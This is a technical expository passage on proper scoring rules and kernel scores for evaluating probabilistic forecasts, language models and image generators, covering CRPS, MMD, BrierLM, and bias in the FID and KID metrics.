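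Leban's account also shows that a loss can be strictly proper for one prediction and not for another. Squared error identifies only the mean of the distribution of clean images given a noisy one. Tweedie's formula uses only that mean when the noise is normal. With noise from a multivariate Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the gradient instead points roughly towards the median of the possible clean images. Scoring the whole distribution requires a different loss, such as the energy score.

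### Exact probabilities for text

Language models do not have the problem of an unknown normalising constant. Their next-token probabilities sum to 1 at each position, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities given to its tokens, so

−log p(w₁,…,w_T) = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁,…,w_{t−1}),

where the last token marks the end of the text. If a three-token text has conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. The usual training loss is therefore the logarithmic score of the full sequence distribution, and it is strictly proper for that distribution as long as the entropy is finite.

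This applies to the distribution the model computes, which may differ from the one that produces the text users see. Many systems sharpen the probabilities or discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and the training loss does not score the altered distribution. Most tokenisers can also split the same string in several ways. The string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these splits, so the loss for any one of them is at least as high as the loss for the string.

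Other proper scores can replace the logarithm at each position. The preceding tokens act as the input x in a predictive model, so the expected total loss is lowest when the model gives the correct next-token distribution after every prefix that can occur. These next-token distributions determine the distribution of whole texts, so a sum of strictly proper token-level scores is also strictly proper for sequences, provided the expected losses are finite. Only the logarithmic score gives the same result when the whole text is treated as a single outcome. For two fair coin tosses, the token-level Brier losses sum to 1, while the Brier loss over the four possible sequences is 0.75. Scoring token by token also avoids the impractical sum over all possible texts.

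According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Shao and colleagues explored training large language models with the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores in 2024. All three scores have the same optimum, but their gradients differ. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.001 and one wrong token has almost all the rest. Raising the correct token's raw output then reduces the logarithmic loss at a rate of 0.999, but the quadratic (Brier) loss at a rate of only 0.004, and the spherical loss also has a very small slope. A model that starts from nearly uniform probabilities over 50,000 tokens therefore learns very slowly under the quadratic and spherical scores, so they are more practical for adjusting a model that already predicts well.

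The scores also differ in how they treat rare tokens. If a token has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it zero, moving the missing probability to another token, the expected Brier loss rises by only 0.000002, but the expected logarithmic loss becomes infinite. A model with limited capacity can therefore neglect rare continuations with almost no penalty under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score it must give some probability to everything that might occur.

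## Scores that need only samples from the model

Kernel scores can evaluate a model that provides samples but no density, by comparing the samples with the outcome and with each other. The CRPS is the simplest example because the outcomes it scores are single numbers.

### Two forms of the CRPS

The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

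S(P,y) = ∫(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

For each threshold x, F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most x. The integrand is therefore the Brier loss for a yes-or-no question, and the CRPS adds up these losses over all thresholds. An equivalent form uses only distances:

S(P,y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast.

The two forms agree because a step at a and a step at b differ only at thresholds between a and b, an interval of length |a − b|. At a threshold x below the outcome y, the steps at X and y differ with probability F(x), and the steps at X and X′ differ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half of the second probability from the first leaves F(x)², the integrand. Above the outcome, the same subtraction leaves (1 − F(x))².

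The first term alone would favor a forecast that collapses to a single point. Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution. A forecast that puts all its probability on 0 is on average 0.80 away from the outcome, while draws from the true distribution are on average 1.13 away. The second term corrects for this by subtracting half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which is 0.56 for the true distribution and 0 for the single point. The expected losses are then 0.56 for the true distribution and 0.80 for the point.

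The score is proper only if the second term has a weight of one half. Among normal forecasts with the correct mean, a weight of 0.4 would make a standard deviation of 0.69 optimal, and a weight of 0.6 would make it 1.60. With a weight of about 0.71 or more, wider forecasts would always score better.

The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error. It can also score the earlier rainfall forecast with its spike at zero, because it needs no density.

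### Three samples and two answers

Suppose a model produces the values 1, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 3. If we treat them as the whole forecast, each with probability 1/3, F is 1/3 between 1 and 2 and 2/3 between 2 and 4. The integral is (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The other form gives the same result. The average distance to the outcome is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3, the average distance between two independent draws is also 4/3, and 4/3 − ½ × 4/3 = 2/3.

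If the three values are a sample from a larger distribution, we may want to score that distribution instead. Two independent draws from the list 1, 2, 4 are the same item a third of the time, and these pairs have distance zero, which pulls the average distance down to 4/3. Independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide, so we average only over the three pairs of different samples. Their distances are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Subtracting half of this average gives a score of 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, an unbiased estimate of the underlying distribution's score.

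For M samples, the two formulas are

plain: (1/M) Σᵢ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

unbiased: (1/M) Σᵢ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

On average the plain formula is too high by E|X − X′|/(2M). Forecasters call the unbiased version fair, because a model does best under it by drawing its samples from the true distribution. The Python library scoringrules uses the plain version by default because, according to its documentation page *Ensemble forecasts*, people who act on a forecast usually have only the listed values, not the distribution behind them.

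The choice of formula can change which model scores best. If the true distribution is a standard normal and each forecast consists of M draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, the plain formula has its lowest expected value when the forecast distribution's standard deviation is less than the true value of 1.

| Draws per forecast | Best standard deviation under the plain formula |
|---|---|
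| 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

*Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses the plain formula with 100 draws for its final tests, which keeps the bias small. Validation during training uses 16 draws, or 4 for two of the data sets. With 4 draws, the formula noticeably favours forecasts that are too narrow.

The unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single case. With two samples, it is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, however far apart they are. These errors average out over many outcomes, so people who train models on the CRPS often draw only two samples per data point, according to *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026).

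Computing every distance takes about M² operations, but sorting the samples first reduces this to about M log M. In sorted order, the jth sample is the larger member of j − 1 pairs and the smaller member of M − j pairs. The distances over all pairs therefore sum to Σⱼ(2j − M − 1)x₍ⱼ₎, where x₍ⱼ₎ is the jth smallest sample, and the unbiased estimate becomes

(1/M) Σᵢ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(M(M − 1))) Σⱼ(2j − M − 1)x₍ⱼ₎.

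For the samples 1, 2 and 4, the last sum is −2 + 0 + 8 = 6, which gives 4/3 − 6/6 = 1/3 again.

Users can't always tell which version a software package computes. *Fixing the Pitfalls of Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation by Kernel Quadrature* (Adachi, Fujisawa and Osborne, 2025) reports biases in two popular estimators, the quantile-based one in the GluonTS forecasting library and a sorted formula based on probability-weighted moments. Whether the sorted formula is biased depends on the version. The one used in the forecasting benchmark *Context is Key* (2024) exactly equals the unbiased estimate. The default version in scoringrules multiplies part of the formula by (M − 1)/M, which turns it into the plain score.

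### From distances to kernels

The energy score extends the CRPS to outcomes with several coordinates by replacing the absolute difference with a power of the ordinary distance:

S(P,y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½E‖X − X′‖^β, with β between 0 and 2.

In one dimension with β = 1, the energy score is the CRPS. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite E‖X‖^β, so β below 1 covers the Cauchy distribution, which the CRPS cannot handle. At β = 2, the forecast's variance cancels between the two terms and the score reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, which is not strictly proper.

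The energy score responds to dependence between coordinates, although often weakly. Averaging the CRPS over the coordinates ignores that dependence altogether.

For images or sentences, a measure of similarity is often easier to find than a suitable distance. A kernel is a symmetric function k(x,y) for which

Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ,xⱼ) ≥ 0

for any outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers a₁, …, aₙ. This condition guarantees that every outcome x has a feature vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many entries, such that k(x,y) = φ(x)·φ(y). For real numbers, for example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²) has the features e^(−x²) √(2ⁿ/n!) xⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

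The mean embedding μ_P is the average feature vector of draws from P. We never have to write it out, because its inner products are averages of the kernel:

μ_P·φ(y) = E k(X,y) and ‖μ_P‖² = E k(X,X′).

The kernel score is

S(P,y) = ‖μ_P‖² − 2μ_P·φ(y) = E k(X,X′) − 2E k(X,y).

The first term raises the loss when draws resemble each other, and the second lowers it when they resemble the outcome. Adding k(y,y), which depends only on the outcome, turns the score into ‖μ_P − φ(y)‖², the squared distance between the forecast's mean embedding and the outcome's features.

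If outcomes follow Q, the average of φ(y) is μ_Q, so the expected score is ‖μ_P‖² − 2μ_P·μ_Q. The entropy is −‖μ_Q‖², and the divergence is

d(P,Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²,

the squared MMD. This is never negative, so every kernel score is proper. Estimating the squared MMD itself requires ‖μ_Q‖², and hence at least two outcomes from the same Q. The score omits that term, so one outcome per forecast is enough.

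Gruber traces the first kernel score to Eaton's 1981 work. In *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) proved that kernel scores are proper without assuming that the kernel is continuous.

The CRPS is the kernel score with k(x,y) = −|x − y|/2. The term E k(X,X′) is then −½E|X − X′| and −2E k(X,y) is E|X − y|, which sum to the CRPS. Steinwart and Ziegel define the kernel score as half of the expression used here. In their convention, the CRPS has the kernel −|x − y|, and the squared MMD is twice the divergence. In both conventions, the divergence of the CRPS is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions.

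Strictly speaking, −|x − y|/2 is not a kernel, because it gives every outcome a similarity of zero with itself and would force every feature vector to be zero. It satisfies the inequality above only when the numbers aᵢ sum to zero. That is enough for comparing two distributions, since the weights in P − Q also sum to zero. Choosing any reference point x₀ produces a true kernel,

k(x,y) = ½(|x − x₀| + |y − x₀| − |x − y|),

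whose score is the CRPS minus |y − x₀|. The features of an outcome are then its step function minus the step at x₀. Averaging them gives the cumulative distribution minus the same step, so the squared distance between forecast and outcome is the original integral.

For a general kernel, the unbiased estimate averages k over pairs of different draws. Including each draw's similarity to itself raises the expected loss by (E k(X,X) − E k(X,X′))/M. Sorting can't speed up the calculation when outcomes have no order, and 1,000 draws have 499,500 pairs. However, the similarities between draws don't depend on the observed outcome, so they only have to be computed once for a forecast that applies to many outcomes.

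### When a kernel score is strictly proper

A kernel score is strictly proper exactly when different distributions have different mean embeddings. Machine-learning researchers call a bounded kernel with this property "characteristic", and Steinwart and Ziegel point out that researchers in forecasting and machine learning had been studying the same condition under different names. Forecasters can therefore build strictly proper scores from kernels already known to be characteristic.

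| Kernel | What the mean embedding determines |
|---|---|
| xy | The mean |
| (xy + 1)² | The mean and the variance |
| Cosine similarity, x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖) | The average direction of the outcomes, ignoring their lengths |
| Gaussian, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) | The whole distribution |
| Laplacian, exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁) | The whole distribution |

In the last row, ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The kernel xy gives squared error again. The kernel (xy + 1)² gives the same score to a standard normal distribution and to a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, because both have mean 0 and variance 1. Gruber notes that a kernel can be useful without being characteristic, and cites the widespread use of cosine similarity to compare texts by meaning. If the kernel compares the outputs of a neural network instead of the raw images or texts, any differences that the network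 discards also have no effect on the score.

Even a characteristic kernel can give almost the same score to very different distributions. Steinwart and Ziegel proved that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the MMD cannot reliably separate distributions that are far apart in total variation. For example, suppose the truth is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecast splits this interval into n equal cells and puts probability 1/n on the midpoint of each. The total variation between them is 1, the largest possible value, because the truth gives those n midpoints no probability. The divergence of the CRPS is only 1/(12n²). With ten midpoints that is 0.0008, compared with an expected loss of 0.167 for the true distribution.

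This matters little for temperatures, since a forecast rounded to the nearest tenth of a degree is about as useful as the original, but the fine detail of an image can matter to the people looking at it. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how much weight different kernels give to such detail. If a kernel score does not change when forecast and outcome move by the same amount, its divergence is a weighted sum of squared differences between the Fourier transforms of P and Q, apart from a possible term for the means. A Fourier transform splits a distribution into waves, and high frequencies represent fine detail. The weight at frequency u is proportional to 1/u² for the CRPS and to exp(−u²/(4γ)) for the Gaussian kernel, which falls much faster at high frequencies. A larger γ gives more weight to detail but makes moderately distant outcomes look equally dissimilar.

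### Symmetry and units

The squared MMD does not change if you swap the prediction and the truth. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with this symmetry, apart from terms that depend only on the outcome. The conditions are that the score is regular, the class of distributions includes those that put all their probability on one outcome, and the supergradient varies continuously with the forecast.

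The main idea of the proof is short. If the divergence is symmetric, then S(P,Q) − H(Q) = S(Q,P) − H(P). Moving the entropies across gives

S(P,Q) + H(P) = S(Q,P) + H(Q).

If B(P,Q) denotes the left-hand side, the equation becomes B(P,Q) = B(Q,P). For a fixed P, the value of B at a mixture of distributions Q is the same mixture of its values at those distributions, because S(P,Q) is an expectation under Q. By symmetry, the same is true for P. The continuity condition extends this from mixtures of a few distributions to averages over all outcomes, so B(P,Q) is the average of some function h(x,y) over independent draws x from P and y from Q. Since B(P,P) = 2H(P), the entropy is ½E h(X,X′), and the score is E h(X,y) − ½E h(X,X′). This is a kernel score with k = −h/2.

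The quadratic score for densities, whose divergence is also symmetric, escapes the theorem because a distribution concentrated on one point has no density.

Requiring that the ranking of forecasters not depend on the units of measurement narrows the choice of kernel score. Suppose two forecasters each predict a single value for a length on each of two days. The first misses by 1 cm both days, while the second is exactly right on the first day and misses by 3 cm on the second. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, their average losses are 0.26 and 0.00, so the second forecaster wins. If we measure in decimetres and keep γ = 1, the losses are −0.98 and −0.91, and the first forecaster wins. Under the CRPS, the average losses are 1 and 1.5 cm, or 0.1 and 0.15 dm, so the first forecaster wins in either unit.

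A score is homogeneous if a change of units multiplies every loss by the same factor. For real-valued outcomes, Waghmare and Ziegel prove that the CRPS is, up to a constant factor, the only kernel score that scales in direct proportion to the unit and depends only on differences between outcomes. For outcomes with several coordinates, the energy scores are the only strictly proper kernel scores that are homogeneous and unaffected by shifts and rotations. These conditions leave the choice of the exponent β open.

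Proportional scaling is less welcome when a single average covers quantities with very different spreads. A station where temperatures vary by 10 degrees can dominate one where they vary by 1. Bolin and Wallin's generalised kernel scores address this by applying a concave, increasing function to the entropy. With the logarithm, the CRPS becomes, up to a constant and a factor,

E|X − y|/E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

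Here a change of units only adds a constant, though the forecast must have some spread.

### Kernel versions of the spherical and logarithmic scores

The simplest kernel for classification is 1 when two outcomes are equal and 0 otherwise. The feature vector of class y then has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, and the mean embedding is the vector of class probabilities p. The kernel score is therefore ‖p‖² − 2p_y, which is the Brier loss minus 1.

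The same kernel is useless for photographs. A generated image almost never equals the outcome pixel for pixel, so every forecast would have zero similarity with every outcome. A kernel that gives partial credit for similar outcomes avoids this. The spherical and logarithmic scores also have kernel versions.

| Kernel version | Loss S(P,y) | Divergence d(P,Q) | With the 0-or-1 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
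| Kernel score | ‖μ_P‖² − 2μ_P·φ(y) | ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² | ‖p‖² − 2p_y |
| Kernel spherical | −μ_P·φ(y)/‖μ_P‖ | ‖μ_Q‖ times (1 − cosine of the angle between μ_P and μ_Q) | −p_y/‖p‖ |
| Kernel log | −φ(y)·(log Σ_P)φ(y) | tr Σ_Q(log Σ_Q − log Σ_P) | −log p_y |

Huszar introduced the kernel spherical score in a 2013 doctoral thesis. It compares only the directions of the mean embeddings, so a characteristic kernel is not enough to make it strictly proper. Suppose the outcome is either 1 or 2, and k(x,y) = xy. Each forecast's embedding is its mean, and different forecasts have different means, so the kernel score is strictly proper. But the means are all positive, so dividing each by its length gives 1, and the kernel spherical score is −y for every forecast. The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem because no two distributions have parallel embeddings under it. Averaging over pairs of different draws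 does not make the estimated score unbiased, because the formula divides by an estimated length.

A mean embedding has no logarithm in general, so the kernel log score uses the matrix Σ_P = E[φ(X)φ(X)ᵀ] instead. Its entries are the average products of pairs of features, and it is infinite if there are infinitely many features. Its eigenvalues are never negative. We take its logarithm by keeping the eigenvectors and replacing each eigenvalue with its logarithm. The trace (tr) is the sum of the diagonal entries. With the 0-or-1 kernel, Σ_P has the class probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the score is −log p_y.

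In *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (2022), Bach showed that the entropy of such matrices, −tr Σ log Σ, shares many properties with ordinary entropy. Gruber derives the kernel log score from that work but leaves experiments with it to future work. The kernel should satisfy k(x,x) = 1, as the Gaussian kernel does, so that every Σ_P has a trace of 1. Otherwise a forecaster could improve their score by favouring outcomes with long feature vectors. Dividing k(x,y) by √(k(x,x)k(y,y)) normalises any kernel for which k(x,x) is always positive (*The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, 2026).

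Similar outcomes contribute less entropy than unrelated ones. If two answers to a question are equally likely and have a similarity of 0, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues of Σ are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. We can estimate the eigenvalues from the table of similarities between samples. When divided by the number of samples, this table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the sample estimate of Σ.

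Estimating the loss for a new outcome is harder. With a Gaussian kernel, the features of any outcome not among the samples point partly in a direction where the estimated Σ_P has an eigenvalue of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes the loss infinite. A practical version must therefore smooth the estimate, for example by adding a small positive number to every eigenvalue, and the result depends on that number. The kernel score needs no such smoothing. *Generalising maximum mean discrepancy* (Tsuchida and Nielsen, 2026) develops kernel versions of functional Bregman divergences more generally.

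### Paths, point patterns and curved spaces

A kernel can compare any objects that have a suitable measure of similarity. Signature kernels compare whole time series using their iterated integrals, which record the order in which changes happen. In *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, Redhead, Lee and colleagues use these kernels because the CRPS misses correlations across a series. They also add censoring, which focuses the score on rare events while keeping it proper. For random patterns of points, such as the locations of earthquakes, one can sum the features of the points in each pattern and apply a Gaussian kernel to the distance between the two sums. This can detect whether the points tend to cluster. Summing the similarities between every point in one pattern and every point in the other cannot, because the mean embedding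 then captures only the expected number of points in each region.

On curved spaces, a score based on an obvious distance may not be strictly proper. Suppose the distance between two wind directions is the angle between them, and the forecast gives north and south equal probability. The angles from any outcome to north and to south add up to 180 degrees, so the average angle is always 90. Half the average angle between two draws from the forecast is 45, so the loss is 90 minus 45, or 45 degrees, whatever the outcome. A forecast of east or west with equal probability gets the same loss, as does one that treats all directions as equally likely. Using the straight-line distance between points on the circle instead of the angle gives the energy score in the plane, which is strictly proper. Steinwart and Ziegel give conditions for finding characteristic kernels on spheres, which meteorologists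 need for forecasts on the surface of the Earth.

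## Evaluating a generative model against a target distribution

A weather model makes a forecast from this morning's measurements, and a proper score can score the forecast directly against the one real outcome. An image generator may have no input, and its developers want to know whether a large set of its images resembles a large set of photographs. A proper score also works for this comparison if we average the losses over all the real items. These averages estimate H(Q) + d(P,Q), so they rank models by their divergence from the target.

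When many real items come from the same distribution, we can often estimate the divergence itself. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013) did this to rank fifteen climate models by how well their distributions of temperature extremes matched re-analysis data, a reconstruction of past weather. It recommends divergences that come from proper scores, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the divergence of the CRPS, and warns that other common choices are not proper.

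### Counting matches between draws

*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) examines which losses remain proper when we can only draw independent samples from the model and the target. It focuses on discrete outcomes, such as sentences up to a fixed length.

The divergence of the Brier score is the squared distance ‖p − q‖² between the model's probabilities p and the target's probabilities q. We assume for now that q is known. If we replace p with the frequencies observed in n draws from the model, the expected loss is ‖p − q‖² plus the variance of those frequencies, which a model can reduce by being overconfident. If the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, the model with the lowest expected loss over ten draws gives heads a probability of 0.056. With five draws or fewer, the best model never produces heads.

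Expanding the squared distance suggests a better estimate:

‖p − q‖² = Σpₓ² − 2Σpₓqₓ + Σqₓ².

The first sum is the probability that two model draws match, the second that a model draw matches a real item, and the third that two real items match. Two model draws x₁ and x₂ and two real items y₁ and y₂ therefore give an unbiased estimate, which adds 1 if x₁ = x₂, adds 1 if y₁ = y₂, and subtracts ½ for each of the four model–real pairs that match.

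For a fair coin as the model and a target that lands heads with probability 0.9, the three match probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.82. The expected estimate is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.82 = 0.32, which equals the squared distance. A single estimate can range from −1 to 2. With more draws, averaging over all pairs gives the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD for the kernel that is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 otherwise.

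Four draws are thus enough for a loss that is strictly proper on average, however many outcomes there are, which Kimpara and colleagues call "somewhat remarkable". But any one estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the target is uniform over a million sentences and the model is uniform over a million different ones. With 100 draws from each, there is a 99% chance that no two draws match, which makes the estimate exactly zero. A perfect model would also get zero about 98% of the time.

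### How many draws a loss needs

The general theorem concerns expected losses that are lowest when p = q. We can estimate such a loss without bias from n model draws and m real items exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most n in p and at most m in q. The degree in p or q is the largest number of that distribution's probabilities multiplied together in any term. According to the paper's abstract, the number of draws must exceed the degree, but by the theorems, a number equal to the degree is enough.

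In one direction of the proof, the probability of any particular sequence of n independent draws is a product of n probabilities, so the expected value of any function of the draws is a polynomial of degree at most n in those probabilities. In the other direction, we can estimate each term of such a polynomial by counting. For example, the share of ordered triples of distinct draws that come out as a, a, b is an unbiased estimate of pₐ²p_b.

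| Expected loss | Model draws needed | Real items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, Σpₓ² − 2Σpₓqₓ | 2 | 1 |
| CRPS | 2 | 1 |
| Squared distance, Σ(pₓ − qₓ)² | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth-power distance, Σ(pₓ − qₓ)⁴ | 4 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy, −Σqₓ log pₓ | No fixed number is enough | 1 |

A loss that uses only one model draw cannot be strictly proper. Its expected value is linear in the model's distribution p, and a linear function that is lowest at an interior point is constant. A familiar example is a loss that checks whether a single generated answer matches the real one. If the two possible answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a model with those probabilities matches 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the more likely answer matches 60% of the time.

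Cross-entropy, the expected logarithmic score, fails because it is not a polynomial in the probabilities. A polynomial in probabilities is always finite, but cross-entropy is infinite when the model gives zero probability to a possible outcome. The same theorem rules out the spherical score, which divides by ‖p‖.

Kimpara and colleagues get around the limit by making the number of draws random. Let it follow a Poisson distribution with mean α, and let T be the number of draws that differ from the real outcome y. Then T is also Poisson, with mean α(1 − p_y), and the average of T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1)/αᵏ is (1 − p_y)ᵏ. Because −log p_y is the sum of (1 − p_y)ᵏ/k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the loss

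Σₖ T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1)/(kαᵏ), for k from 1 to T,

has exactly −log p_y as its expected value. If α = 10, five non-matching draws give a loss of 0.62 and fifteen give 6.77.

This loss is finite for every sample, but its variance is infinite unless the model is certain of the outcome. The last term of the sum is (T − 1)!/αᵀ, which grows so quickly with T that its square has no finite average. In the paper's experiments, which compared pairs of distributions over 10,000 outcomes, the Poisson estimates were consistently too low, as would happen if part of the average came from very large values that rarely occur. But with about 92,000 draws or more, the average estimates of both the squared distance and the cross-entropy were within about 10% of the true values.

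### A sample-only score for language models

Most language models provide exact probabilities, so evaluating them doesn't require these estimates. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces an exception called CALM, which compresses several tokens into a vector of real numbers, generates the next vector in a single step, and decodes it back into tokens. CALM can produce samples but cannot calculate the probability of a text. Its training loss can't be used to compare it with other models either, because the size of the loss depends on how the vectors encode the text.

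They therefore used the Brier score, estimated from two draws and the real continuation. In the loss convention, the estimate is −1 if at least one draw is correct, 0 if the draws give different wrong answers, and 1 if they give the same wrong answer. The penalty for repeating a wrong answer discourages overconfidence, and counting only correct answers would omit it.

The BrierLM metric reverses the sign of the Brier score so that higher is better. It is 100 times the geometric mean of four average scores, for the next one, two, three and four tokens, with each sequence treated as a single outcome. The correct distribution maximizes each average, so it also maximizes BrierLM as long as all four are positive. Although the estimates of the four averages are unbiased, taking their geometric mean introduces a bias, which should be small on a large test set.

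Shao and colleagues trained CALM with four tokens per vector and compared it with standard Transformers on text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 5.72 |
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 6.05 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 6.58 |
| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.07 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 8.53 |
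| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 8.98 |

The smallest CALM scores slightly below the smallest Transformer but needs 44% less training compute. The best possible BrierLM is well below 100 because the next few words are usually uncertain. Its exact value depends on how predictable the text is, so the table does not show how close any model is to perfect.

For the standard models, whose probabilities are available, Shao and colleagues also compared BrierLM with cross-entropy at different stages of training. The rank correlation was −0.991, so the two measures ordered the checkpoints almost identically. Both measures improve as a model trains, however, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. They could still rank two finished models with different strengths differently, because the Brier score barely penalizes a model for neglecting rare tokens. An advantage of BrierLM is that it also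 applies to models that generate text by diffusion, for which researchers usually have to rely on bounds on the likelihood. Other sample-based evaluations, such as asking another language model to judge the text, do not guarantee that the true distribution scores best.

### Two distances for images

Exact matches are useless for photographs, so image metrics compare features. These usually come from Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers.

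The Inception Score, an early metric, is not proper because it uses only the generated images and not the target distribution. It is high when the network classifies each image confidently and the classes are varied. A model that produced one clear picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes could get the maximum score, however little its output resembled the target distribution.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the squared MMD between real and generated features with the kernel

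k(x,y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

where d is the number of features. The KID is the divergence of a kernel score, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, since this kernel compares only the means, covariances and third moments of the features.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is more popular. It uses only the means m_P and m_Q and the covariance matrices C_P and C_Q of the generated and real features:

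FID = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + tr(C_P + C_Q − 2(C_P C_Q)^½).

This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. The features are far from normally distributed. They are never negative, and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. *FLD+* (2024) describes a mixture of four normal distributions that has a Fréchet distance of zero from a single normal distribution, because the two have the same mean and covariance.

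With one feature, the FID is (μ − m)² + (σ − s)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the generated feature, and m and s are those of the real one. This case shows that the FID is not the divergence of a proper score. Take two models with μ = 0, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 0. The first model's FID minus the second's is 1 − 2s. If the FID were the divergence of a proper score, this difference would be an average over real outcomes, so its value for an equal mixture of two targets would be the average of its values for each. Suppose the real feature is always −1 in one target and always 1 in the other. For either target, s is 0 and the difference is 1. For their equal mixture, s is 1 and the difference is −1 instead of 1.

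The correct distribution still has an FID of zero, so no other model can beat it if we know the exact means and covariances. But no loss for individual real images has the FID as its divergence. If we replace the target with a single image, the formula favors a model with no variety, as in the earlier Wasserstein example. This problem comes from the FID's formula rather than from its use of only means and covariances, since the Dawid–Sebastiani score also uses only the forecast's mean and covariance and is proper.

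### Bias in the FID

The standard deviation also makes the FID hard to estimate. If a model's feature is 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)), which is not a polynomial in a. The expected value of any function of a fixed number of draws is a polynomial in a, so it cannot equal the FID for every a. *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves in general that no unbiased estimator of the FID exists.

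The usual estimate of the FID substitutes sample means and covariances for the true ones, which tends to make it too high, by different amounts for different models. Suppose we know that the real feature is standard normal, but have only ten draws from each model. A model with the correct standard deviation of 1 has an expected estimate of 0.155, while a model with a standard deviation of 0.9 has a lower, and therefore better, expected estimate of 0.140. Squared distance with observed frequencies and the plain version of the CRPS have the same problem, and in all three cases the model with the best expected score is too narrow.

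In a simulation with 2,048 features, *Demystifying MMD GANs* compared two artificial models whose true FIDs were known. The table gives the average estimates over 100 repetitions.

| Samples per estimate | Model A, true FID 1,123.0 | Model B, true FID 1,114.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,133.7 | 1,136.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,128.0 | 1,126.4 |

With 50,000 samples, the usual number, the worse model got the better FID in all 100 repetitions. The estimates varied so little that their spread gave no sign of the error. With real photographs, the FID between 10,000 training and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample size grew, although both sets come from essentially the same distribution. The KID was close to zero with only 2,000 images. Because the KID compares every pair of images, the paper recommends averaging it over several small batches.

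*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) points out that using the same number of samples for every model doesn't make the comparison fair, because the bias depends on the generator. It proposes extrapolating to an infinite number of samples. The main part of the bias is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The simplest version therefore computes the FID once from a third of the samples and once from the other two thirds, then subtracts the first estimate from twice the second. This cancels the 1/n term and leaves only smaller ones.

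In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that for normal features the worst-case bias of the usual estimate grows as d²/n, while its random error grows only as √(d/n). They developed estimators that remove more of the bias and tested them on seven ImageNet generators, using estimates from 300,000 samples as the reference. One of the new methods was about as accurate with 10,000 samples as the earlier extrapolation was with 50,000. The sampling bias can therefore be largely corrected, at least for features like these, but the FID still depends only on means and covariances.

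### Better scores without better images

Several ImageNet generators now have lower FIDs than real photographs, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. According to *FeaTok* (2026), ImageNet's validation images have an FID of 1.68 against its training set.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) showed how easily this can happen by using the Fréchet distance as a training loss. *FeaTok* reports that this kind of training on Inception features reduced one generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 without producing the best images. Training on features from newer networks improved object structure but made the FID worse. *AdvFD* (2026) calls the problem "Fréchet hacking". A generator's results keep improving on the features it trains on but improve much more slowly on other features.

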